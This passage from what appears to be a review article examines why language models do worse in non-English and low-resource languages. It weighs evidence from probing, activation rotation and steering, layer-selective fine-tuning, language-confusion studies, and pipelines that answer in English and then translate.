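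Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, looked for such facts in eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used 1,500 simple claims, half of them true, about matters such as capitals, shared borders and twin cities. The claims were in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The models had to answer TRUE or FALSE in English, whatever the language of the claim.

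The researchers scored each claim by subtracting the model's score for FALSE from its score for TRUE. They report AUROC, the chance that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for guessing. They compared the model's own answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's state at an earlier layer.

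The three-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.523 on Arabic claims, which is barely better than guessing, while a probe on its states reached 0.871. On average over the eight models, the results were:

| Measure | English | Other seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 0.870 | 0.823 |
| Linear probe | 0.935 | 0.910 |

Ahmad and colleagues divide the difference between English and the other languages into two parts of similar size. About 0.026 comes from states that contain less information about whether the claim is true, which could reflect weaker understanding or weaker recall. The other 0.021 comes from the model making less use of the information they do contain.

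They propose that this information is rotated, meaning it lies along different directions in the state than in English. Suppose a state has only two numbers and the output depends only on the first. In English, true claims have states (2, 1) and (2, −1), and false ones have (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the first number separates them. In Arabic, the same true claims have states (4, 7) and (6, 7), and the false ones have (4, 3) and (6, 3). The second number separates true from false, but the first is 4 or 6 in both groups, so the output is no better than chance.

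Their correction, RoSh, moves the Arabic states to where the English ones are and turns them:

new state = (old state − average Arabic state) · R + average English state

R is a rotation. In the example, the average Arabic state is (5, 5) and the average English state is (0, 0). Subtracting the Arabic average from the claim's Arabic state, (4, 7), gives (−1, 2). Rotating that a quarter turn clockwise gives (2, 1), the claim's English state.

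In the real models, the researchers calculated R as the rotation that brought the paired states from 750 claims in both languages closest together. They applied the correction at up to three layers, only at the position where the model gives its answer, and tested it on the other 750 claims. The average score outside English rose from 0.823 to 0.859, and Llama's score in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841.

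A probe can find information that a model never uses, so a high probe score alone is weak evidence. The correction is better evidence because the model itself gives the improved answers, with its parameters unchanged. A rotation can't add information about whether a particular claim is true, since it treats every claim in a language the same way. When the researchers matched each claim with the wrong English claim before calculating R, the score fell to 0.621, well below its starting value, so simply disturbing the states does not explain the gain.

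This is a third possibility besides poor understanding or recall and poor conversion. The model had enough information to judge the claim, and it didn't have to find a word in another language, because TRUE is the same word for every claim. But the information reached the later layers in a form they used poorly. The best layers for the correction were mostly in the upper middle of the model, though some were much earlier. For Arabic in the small Llama, they were layers 14, 16 and 20 of 28. Whether the fault lies in the layers that produce the unusual form or in those that use it poorly is partly a matter of definition, since changing either might help.

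The researchers infer the rotation from the success of the correction. They have withdrawn an earlier claim that the direction separating true from false is nearly at right angles to the direction used to produce the output. Almost any two directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the researchers found the same angle in English, where the output worked well.

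The correction also did little in some cases, such as in the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where the Arabic score rose only from 0.642 to 0.658. None of the seven languages is low-resource, and the method needs several hundred translated claims in each language. In Yoruba or Marathi, much more of the loss could come from missing information, which no rotation can restore.

### How states differ in low-resource languages

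*Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) covers three languages with very little text: Aranese (a variety of Occitan spoken in Spain), Guarani (from Paraguay and its neighbours) and Jinghpaw (from northern Myanmar). The researchers compared these with English, German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian on 997 translated sentences.

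At each layer, the researchers linked the tokens of a sentence into a tree according to how close their states were. They then counted how many tokens they would have to insert or delete to turn the English tree into the tree for the translation, and divided by the length of the longer sentence. In Gemma 3 (four billion parameters) and Qwen3 (eight billion), the trees for the three low-resource languages differed most from the English ones. In Olmo 3, which was trained mainly on English, the low-resource trees did not stand out in this way. The pattern in the smaller models was similar in the early, middle and late layers, so its cause is not confined to the late layers.

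Differences in token counts could explain much of this result, however. Gemma's tokeniser splits the average sentence into 27 tokens in English, 35 in German and 55 in Jinghpaw. Turning a tree of 27 tokens into one of 55 takes at least 28 insertions, so the distance between English and Jinghpaw can't be below 28/55, or 0.51. For German, the minimum is 8/35, or 0.23. The same calculation gives 0.41 for Aranese and 0.47 for Guarani, which puts the three low-resource languages in the order that Sakajo and colleagues found.

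The study's translation scores are more direct evidence of poor understanding. When translating into English, Gemma scored 35 BLEU from German, 16 from Aranese, 4 from Guarani and 1 from Jinghpaw. It can write English, so it must have understood almost nothing of the Jinghpaw. Yet when the researchers averaged the states of all the tokens in a sentence, the cosine similarity between English and every other language was close to 0.9 in the middle layers. High similarity to English on this measure therefore does not show that a model has understood a sentence.

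Other measures of similarity may be more informative. *DEPART* (2026) compares how a model's states are arranged in each language and in English. Of six language characteristics, similarity to English in this arrangement was the only one clearly associated with higher scores in understanding, reasoning and generation. The association was strongest for reasoning, with a coefficient of 0.094, and weakest for generation, at 0.053. We would expect the opposite order if unusual states mainly harmed the production of words, though a correlation can't identify a cause.

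### Strengthening features from English

A model may also understand a question well enough but fail to start the kind of reasoning it would use in English. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* by strengthening features that accompany successful reasoning in English.

They used a sparse autoencoder to break the state at layer 20 into features. From problems that a model solved in English but not in the target language, they selected features that had been the strongest at some point in the English solutions and never in the failed ones. They dropped the most frequent half of these, which tend to reflect general habits of writing, and the rarest tenth. The steering vector was

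v = α · Σ (average strength in English − average strength in the target language) · feature direction

with the sum running over the selected features and α setting the overall strength. They added v at layer 20 for every token that the model wrote. These are the results on MGSM for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and, in the last row, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5:

| Model and language | Original accuracy | With steering |
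|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Swahili | 75.6% | 79.2% |
| Gemma, Telugu | 74.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemma, Bengali | 75.6% | 81.2% |
| Gemma, Thai | 78.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, Swahili | 15.2% | 19.6% |

About 97 percent of the sentences in Gemma's Swahili solutions were in Swahili both before and after steering, so Gemma did not simply switch to English. Of the 28 features selected for Korean, 25 were active in both English and Korean text, but often more weakly in Korean. One feature, which responded most to the Korean word for "need", had a peak activation of 28 in Korean and 64 in English. Song and colleagues conclude that the model has the reasoning ability but uses it less in some languages.

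The gains are small, and the controls only partly support this conclusion. Gemma's improvement in Swahili was nine problems out of 250. The researchers also chose the features using right and wrong answers on the same benchmarks. On a harder set of mathematics problems, random features worked worse than the selected ones in Thai and Korean but slightly better in Vietnamese. In Swahili, the steered Qwen still failed four problems out of five, so most of its failures must have another cause.

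Besides layer 20, the researchers tried steering at layers 4, 12, 34 and 38 of Gemma's 42. In Korean, accuracy improved at every depth except layer 38, where it fell slightly below the unsteered model's. Because steering helps at layer 4 but not at layer 38, it probably changes how the model works out the answer rather than how it puts the answer into words.

This also suggests that some of the 58.55 points Kang and colleagues attribute to understanding could reflect failures of reasoning. An English translation gives the model the question's meaning, but it may also activate reasoning that the Swahili version activates only weakly. In either case, the failure occurs before the model has an answer to convert.

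## Retraining or bypassing the late layers

If conversion is the main fault, changing only the late layers should improve a model's writing in a low-resource language without changing its understanding of that language. The linear shortcut and the translation vector that researchers tried on factual questions did not change the model's parameters, and most of the languages in those tests had plenty of text. Retraining chosen layers is a more lasting change, and researchers have tried it on languages in which a model has little ability.

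### Training from either end

Salim, Ku and Pao (2026), in *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, taught the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 two Indonesian languages that they class as low-resource, Javanese and Sundanese. Their training text was a set of 52,000 instructions with replies, which Google Translate had put into each language. They trained many copies of the model on it and let a different set of the 32 layers change in each copy:

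- **From the front:** the first 2 layers, then the first 4, and so on up to all 32. The table that gives each token its initial state could change too.
- **From the rear:** the last 2 layers, then the last 4, and so on, together with the output matrix.
- **From both ends:** equal numbers of first and last layers, starting with 2 of each, together with both the table and the output matrix.

They then tested each copy on translation into the new language, to measure generation, and out of it, to measure comprehension.

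Training the last ten layers gave high accuracy on words translated into the new language, while training the first ten gave no improvement. For words translated out of the new language, training the first layers soon brought the model close to the fully trained version. Training from the last layer backward did almost nothing for these words until the trained block reached the first layers. Training the last layers also did worse than training the first on sentiment classification and primary-school language questions, which mostly require reading.

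Training only the outermost eight of the model's 32 layers gave results within 2 to 3 percent of full training. To test whether the position of these layers mattered or only their number, Salim and colleagues kept training eight layers but moved the two groups inward four layers at a time: 0–3 and 28–31, then 4–7 and 24–27, then 8–11 and 20–23, and finally the single block 12–19. Results got worse as the trained layers moved inward, most of all in word translation, where the model with only the central block trained did about as badly as the untrained model.

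The order of training mattered as well. When the researchers trained the front layers and then the rear ones, translation into Javanese was only slightly worse than when they trained both at once, but in the reverse order it was almost 10 percent worse. They suggest that the model forgets part of what it learned first. Another possibility is that the rear layers had adapted to the states they received from the front layers, and training the front layers afterward changed those states.

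### Where a language can be learned

This result clearly shows where training can add a language, but it is weaker evidence about why an existing model fails. Llama-2 may never have learned most of the Javanese words in the test. Training the rear layers could have taught it those words or made words it had already learned easier to produce, and accuracy would rise either way. A test on words that never occur in the text used for this training would help separate the two explanations, because a model that improved on them must have learned something about them earlier.

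The front-layer results also suggest that conversion is not the only fault. Training the front layers greatly improved translation out of Javanese, so the original model must have understood the language poorly. The findings come from two related languages, Javanese and Sundanese. Google Translate supplied the training text and the test words in both languages, so a high score may partly reflect agreement with Google's word choices.

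The division between the two ends looks less strict in a study with much more text. Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 1.2 billion tokens of Swahili. They used low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust a layer while its original parameters stay fixed. In every version, they also trained the table of initial states and the output matrix. The following table compares a version with adapters in mostly late layers and one with adapters in mostly early layers:

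| Test in Swahili | Before training | First layer and last ten | First ten layers and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 39.2% | 47.4% | 47.0% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 61.0% | 64.4% | 63.3% |
| Cause or effect of an event | 55.0% | 63.6% | 62.8% |
| Right ending for a story | 55.9% | 63.1% | 62.9% |

All four tests measure comprehension, so the version with ten early layers should have scored higher if models learned to understand only in those layers. It scored slightly lower on each. One early layer and the table of initial states may be enough to learn comprehension with this much text, or late layers may also help a model choose between answers. No test required the models to write Swahili, so the comparison doesn't test the claim about generation.

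One practical reason to train only some layers is to protect the languages a model already knows. After Owodunni and Kumar trained the whole model on Swahili, its accuracy on the cause-and-effect test in Spanish fell from 81 to 57 percent. It fell only to 70 percent with adapters in the first ten and last two layers, and to 71 percent with adapters in every layer, so the protection seems to have come from the adapters rather than the choice of layers. *Enemray* (2026) adapts a 42-layer model to Hassaniya Arabic. It uses the same arrangement, the first ten and last two layers, for training on raw text, then trains the model to follow instructions using every layer.

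Other adaptation studies are consistent with the idea that the two ends of the model matter, but they don't show which end caused the errors. Chen and Lai (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, found that training on Tibetan mainly changed a Qwen model's input embedding table and output matrix. However, the parameters that change most are not necessarily the ones that caused the errors. Translation also remained poor after training. In a related Qwen model, the chrF score for translation from Chinese into Tibetan rose only from 2.2 to 6.6.

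*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a Llama model on Xhosa text without translations roughly doubled its low scores for translation into Xhosa from English, French and German. For Aya, Xhosa text alone worked slightly better than translated sentence pairs. If the models mainly lacked links between English-centred concepts and Xhosa words, sentence pairs should have helped much more than Xhosa alone. The models apparently needed to learn more Xhosa, and could connect at least some of it to meanings they already had.

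### Right answers in the wrong language

Late-layer training has produced its most striking results on a different problem, language confusion, in which a model replies in the wrong language. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) scored each reply on whether the answer was correct and whether a language-identification program recognised the required language. The separate scores distinguish correct answers in the wrong language from wrong answers in the required language.

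They compared Qwen3-32B and the seven-billion-parameter BLOOM in English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Some prompts were entirely in one language and included an instruction to reason and answer in that language. Others combined English instructions with a question in another language, offered wrong options in English, or gave the right option in both languages.

On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge in Spanish, Qwen got 76 percent right but replied in Spanish only 0.3 percent of the time. When BLOOM had to find answers in a passage, it used the required language for 98 percent of its replies, but its answers scored only 4 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. Controlling the language in the late layers could plausibly help Qwen, but BLOOM needed to get better at the task itself.

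Tamo and colleagues used the logit lens to read words from each layer of Qwen, then identified the words' language to see where the model settled on one. English dominated until about layer 55 of 64, and the required language became more common only after that. The model's averaged states for the same question in different languages stayed very similar from layer 6 to layer 55, then began to diverge.

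The researchers therefore trained only the last two layers of Qwen and the last layer of BLOOM. The training set contained 2,500 business questions before they set aside a fifth for validation, and each came with reasoning in the language of the question. They tested the models on other subjects, on school mathematics and on finding answers in passages. These are Qwen's results:

| Test | In the required language, before | Last layers trained | All layers trained | Task score, before | Last layers trained | All layers trained |
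|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, English instructions | 8% | 100% | 100% | 61 | 74 | 79 |
| Mathematics, prompts in one language | 66% | 99% | 99% | 67 | 87 | 91 |
| Passages, prompts in one language | 81% | 100% | 100% | 56 | 56 | 58 |
| Passages, prompts in Hindi | 85% | 100% | 100% | 30 | 17 | 18 |

Training less than 5 percent of the parameters controlled the output language about as well as training all of them. Mathematics scores also rose, but probably not because of better conversion between languages. Qwen's score on English mathematics problems rose from 66 to 96 percent after the same training, and answering an English question in English requires no conversion. The training examples may instead have taught the model to lay out its reasoning and answer in the expected form.

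After the training, Qwen always replied in Hindi, but its score on Hindi passages fell by more than two-fifths. With English instructions, it had scored 46 on the same passages, while only 1 percent of its replies counted as Hindi. Its score after training was 31. Before training, it had probably reasoned in English and copied the answer from the Hindi passage. A model that reasons better in English can lose accuracy when it has to reason in the user's language, even if the training changes its late layers as intended.

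Tamo and colleagues also trained randomly chosen layers as a control, and Qwen's mathematics score fell to 0.13 percent. They conclude that choosing the right layers is important. But some of their runs that trained the right layers also failed. Training Qwen's last four layers for four rounds cut its accuracy on general-knowledge questions to 5 percent, while training the last five for the same time raised it to 74 percent. Training seems to have been unstable, so the failure with random layers is weak evidence about where a model controls its language.

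### Better words or only the right language?

None of these scores measures whether Qwen chose better words. The answers were letters, numbers or phrases that the model could copy from the passage, and the language-identification program does not distinguish wrong Hindi words from right ones.

A workshop paper, *CoCo-CoLa* (Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), comes closer because the models had to write the answers to factual questions themselves. It tested three Llama models and one Gemma model with one to eight billion parameters. For questions whose answers differ between English and the language asked, the measure is

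ratio = correct answers in the language of the question / correct answers in that language or in English

Rahmati and colleagues first trained each model to answer such questions in English only. When they then asked questions in another language, the models were often about as accurate as versions trained in that language, provided that English answers counted. But they gave most of their correct answers in English. The researchers next trained just the later layers, roughly the last third to half of each model, on a small set with 200 examples per language. The results for Hindi were:

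| Model | Correct in Hindi or English, before | Share of those in Hindi | Correct in Hindi or English, after | Share of those in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29% | 13% | 28% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38% | 10% | 34% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 11% | 32% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48% | 9% | 37% | 84% |

Multiplying the columns gives the share of all questions that a model answered correctly in Hindi, which rose from about 4 percent in each model to between 25 and 31 percent. The models needed the right Hindi words for these answers, and 200 examples can't have taught them many new ones, so they must have known most of the words already and answered in English by default. For Hindi, changing the late layers let the models use an ability they already had.

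The table also shows that fewer answers were correct overall after the training, with Gemma losing more than ten percentage points. Evidently, some of the answers it had given correctly in English were wrong in Hindi. The ratio doesn't reflect this loss because it counts wrong Hindi words in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Missing Hindi vocabulary could explain part of the loss, though the small training set may also have made the model worse at the task.

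Training early layers sometimes worked almost as well as training late ones. When the researchers trained only on Hindi, training the later half of the three-billion-parameter Llama brought the ratio to 88 percent, while training the earlier half brought it to 26 percent, as one would expect if the late layers were at fault. But in Gemma, training the last 14 layers brought it to 96 percent and training the first 20 brought it to 93 percent. Early layers can apparently learn to pass on an instruction to answer in Hindi, so when training a set of layers fixes the problem, the fault wasn't always in those layers.

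Rahmati and colleagues note that most of their languages have a moderate or large amount of text, and *LinguaMap* includes no truly low-resource language. The nearest evidence comes from *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025), which strengthened the neurons associated with one language while a model translated from English. Scores in Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili rose for most models when the prompt did not name the target language, but the improvement was smaller when it did. Much of the gain must therefore have come from getting the model to write in the right language.

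The choice of word also seems to depend on components partly separate from those that control the language. *Translation Heads* (2026) identifies some attention heads in Gemma models that affect the language of a translation and others that affect its content. In translation into English, switching off either kind left the output in English but made the translation much worse. Better control of the language would not by itself restore what the content heads do.

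### Removing the step into Urdu

Another approach is to stop the late layers from changing the language, rather than improve them. *MALT* (Bajwa, 2025) does this for Urdu, which has 230 million speakers but which the paper classes as low-resource for language models. The model reads a question in Urdu and answers in English, and a separate system translates the answer into Urdu.

The method starts from 16 questions in both languages. Bajwa ran them through two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-3b, and averaged the states at a late layer, the 24th of Gemma's 26 and the 25th of Llama's 28. The direction that separates the languages is

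d = (average Urdu state − average English state) / length of that difference

Dividing by the length makes d one unit long. While the model answers a new Urdu question, the method removes this direction from its states:

new state = old state − (old state · d) d

The product in brackets measures how far the state points in the Urdu direction, and the subtraction reduces that component to zero. For example, if d = (0, 1), the state (3, 2) becomes (3, 0). Everything at right angles to d stays the same, ideally including the information needed for the answer.

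Bajwa tested the method on 223 questions that ChatGPT wrote, such as how blockchain works or how to reduce plastic waste. A person fluent in both languages counted a reply as correct if it was fluent and relevant. The share of correct replies rose from 11.6 to 55 percent for Llama and from 0 to 15.6 percent for Gemma.

Llama's result is good evidence that it understood many questions it could not answer in readable Urdu. The paper also describes the English text as the model's internal response with the Urdu step removed. This is harder to establish, because the model generates each word based on the words before it. Once the first words are in English, it is continuing an English text, and it is far more capable in English. The complete answer may not have existed inside the model when it was writing Urdu.

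The score also leaves out the translation into Urdu, because the rater judged the English replies before translation so that translation errors would not count. The 55 percent is therefore the share of usable English answers, and nobody measured how many of the Urdu answers were usable. The definition of a correct reply did not include factual accuracy. The study also did not compare the method with simply telling the model in the prompt to answer in English, which might have worked as well without changing the model's states.

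Most of Gemma's replies were still wrong, and the examples suggest that it often hadn't understood the question. It read the Urdu word for "gene" as "jinn", a spirit, and wrote about jinn in the Quran. It answered a question about ocean acidification by describing engine trouble in a Suzuki Swift. Llama answered a question about the science of elasticity by describing lachha, a layered flatbread with a similar name in Urdu. Removing a direction may also damage other information in a state, so misunderstanding need not explain every failure. But trouble putting a correct concept into Urdu is unlikely to explain these mistakes about the subject.

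### Answering in English and translating afterwards

Any system that answers in English needs a translator good enough to make the detour worthwhile. Suppose that a model gives an acceptable answer to a share a of questions when it writes the target language itself, and to a share b when it writes English. If a share t of the good English answers survive translation, the detour helps when

b · t > a

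For the Llama model in *MALT*, t must exceed 11.6/55, or 21 percent, which a decent system for Urdu should manage easily. If a model gave acceptable answers to 60 percent of questions in the target language and 80 percent in English, t would have to exceed 75 percent. The option therefore becomes less attractive as models learn to write the language themselves.

The languages that models write worst often have the worst translation systems too. The Romansh model that clearly beat Gemini at writing Sutsilvan shows that a small specialised system can be worth using. But human raters gave even the strongest systems low ratings for translation into low-resource languages. If the same few texts limit both the language model and the translator, adding the translator may only move the failure from one to the other.

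How much to translate depends on the task. *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) tested prompts in 35 languages, varying whether the instruction, the text, the examples and the output were in English. The study used Google Translate for translation and converted the output to the language of the reference answer before scoring it. With GPT-3.5, asking for summaries in English was associated with slightly better results in Nepali and Uzbek and slightly worse ones in French and Portuguese. The best mix of English and Nepali scored 31 percent higher than a prompt entirely in Nepali and 28 percent higher than one entirely in English.

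For questions about a passage, leaving the passage in the original language usually worked better. In Malayalam, the best mixture scored seven times as high as translating everything. Part of that difference must come from the scoring, which rewards the exact words of the passage, since a phrase rarely survives two translations unchanged. Still, for at least some tasks, the results favour keeping the user's text in its original language and changing only the language of the answer. The models were GPT-3.5 and others of its generation, so these effect sizes may be out of date.

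Translating the input as well can help a model that understands a language poorly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), machine-translating Romanian claims into English raised a Llama model's accuracy from 18 to 51 percent, and translating Greek claims raised it from 25 to 64 percent. The model reached 80 percent on the original English claims. The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to context that translation lost or simplified before the claim reached the model.

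Lost information can also change the opinion a text seems to express. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared ratings of models' replies in the original language with ratings of the same replies in English translation. For Zulu, the translated replies were rated as more supportive of limits on rights. The differences were small for better-resourced languages.

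Bajwa argues that leaving the question in Urdu preserves its cultural context, which a translation into English might lose. The evidence is a handful of examples, including the replies about jinn and flatbread. In both replies, the model associated the Urdu words with things familiar to many Urdu speakers but misread the question. Bajwa acknowledges that nobody has measured how much cultural content survives.

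Even if the question stays in Urdu, information can be lost when the English answer is translated into Urdu. Urdu has several words for "you", which differ in politeness and familiarity, and an English answer doesn't show which one the user would expect. The translator has to guess unless it is also given the question. An English answer may also replace a local term with a rough equivalent, which the translator then renders literally.

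An answer that a model writes directly in the target language may also sound unnatural. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found stylistic traces typical of translation in text that models had written directly. These traces were more common in languages other than English, even in German and Spanish, which have plenty of training text. For a language that a model writes badly, a separate translator may therefore harm the style less than expected, and the greater risk is that the translator changes the meaning.
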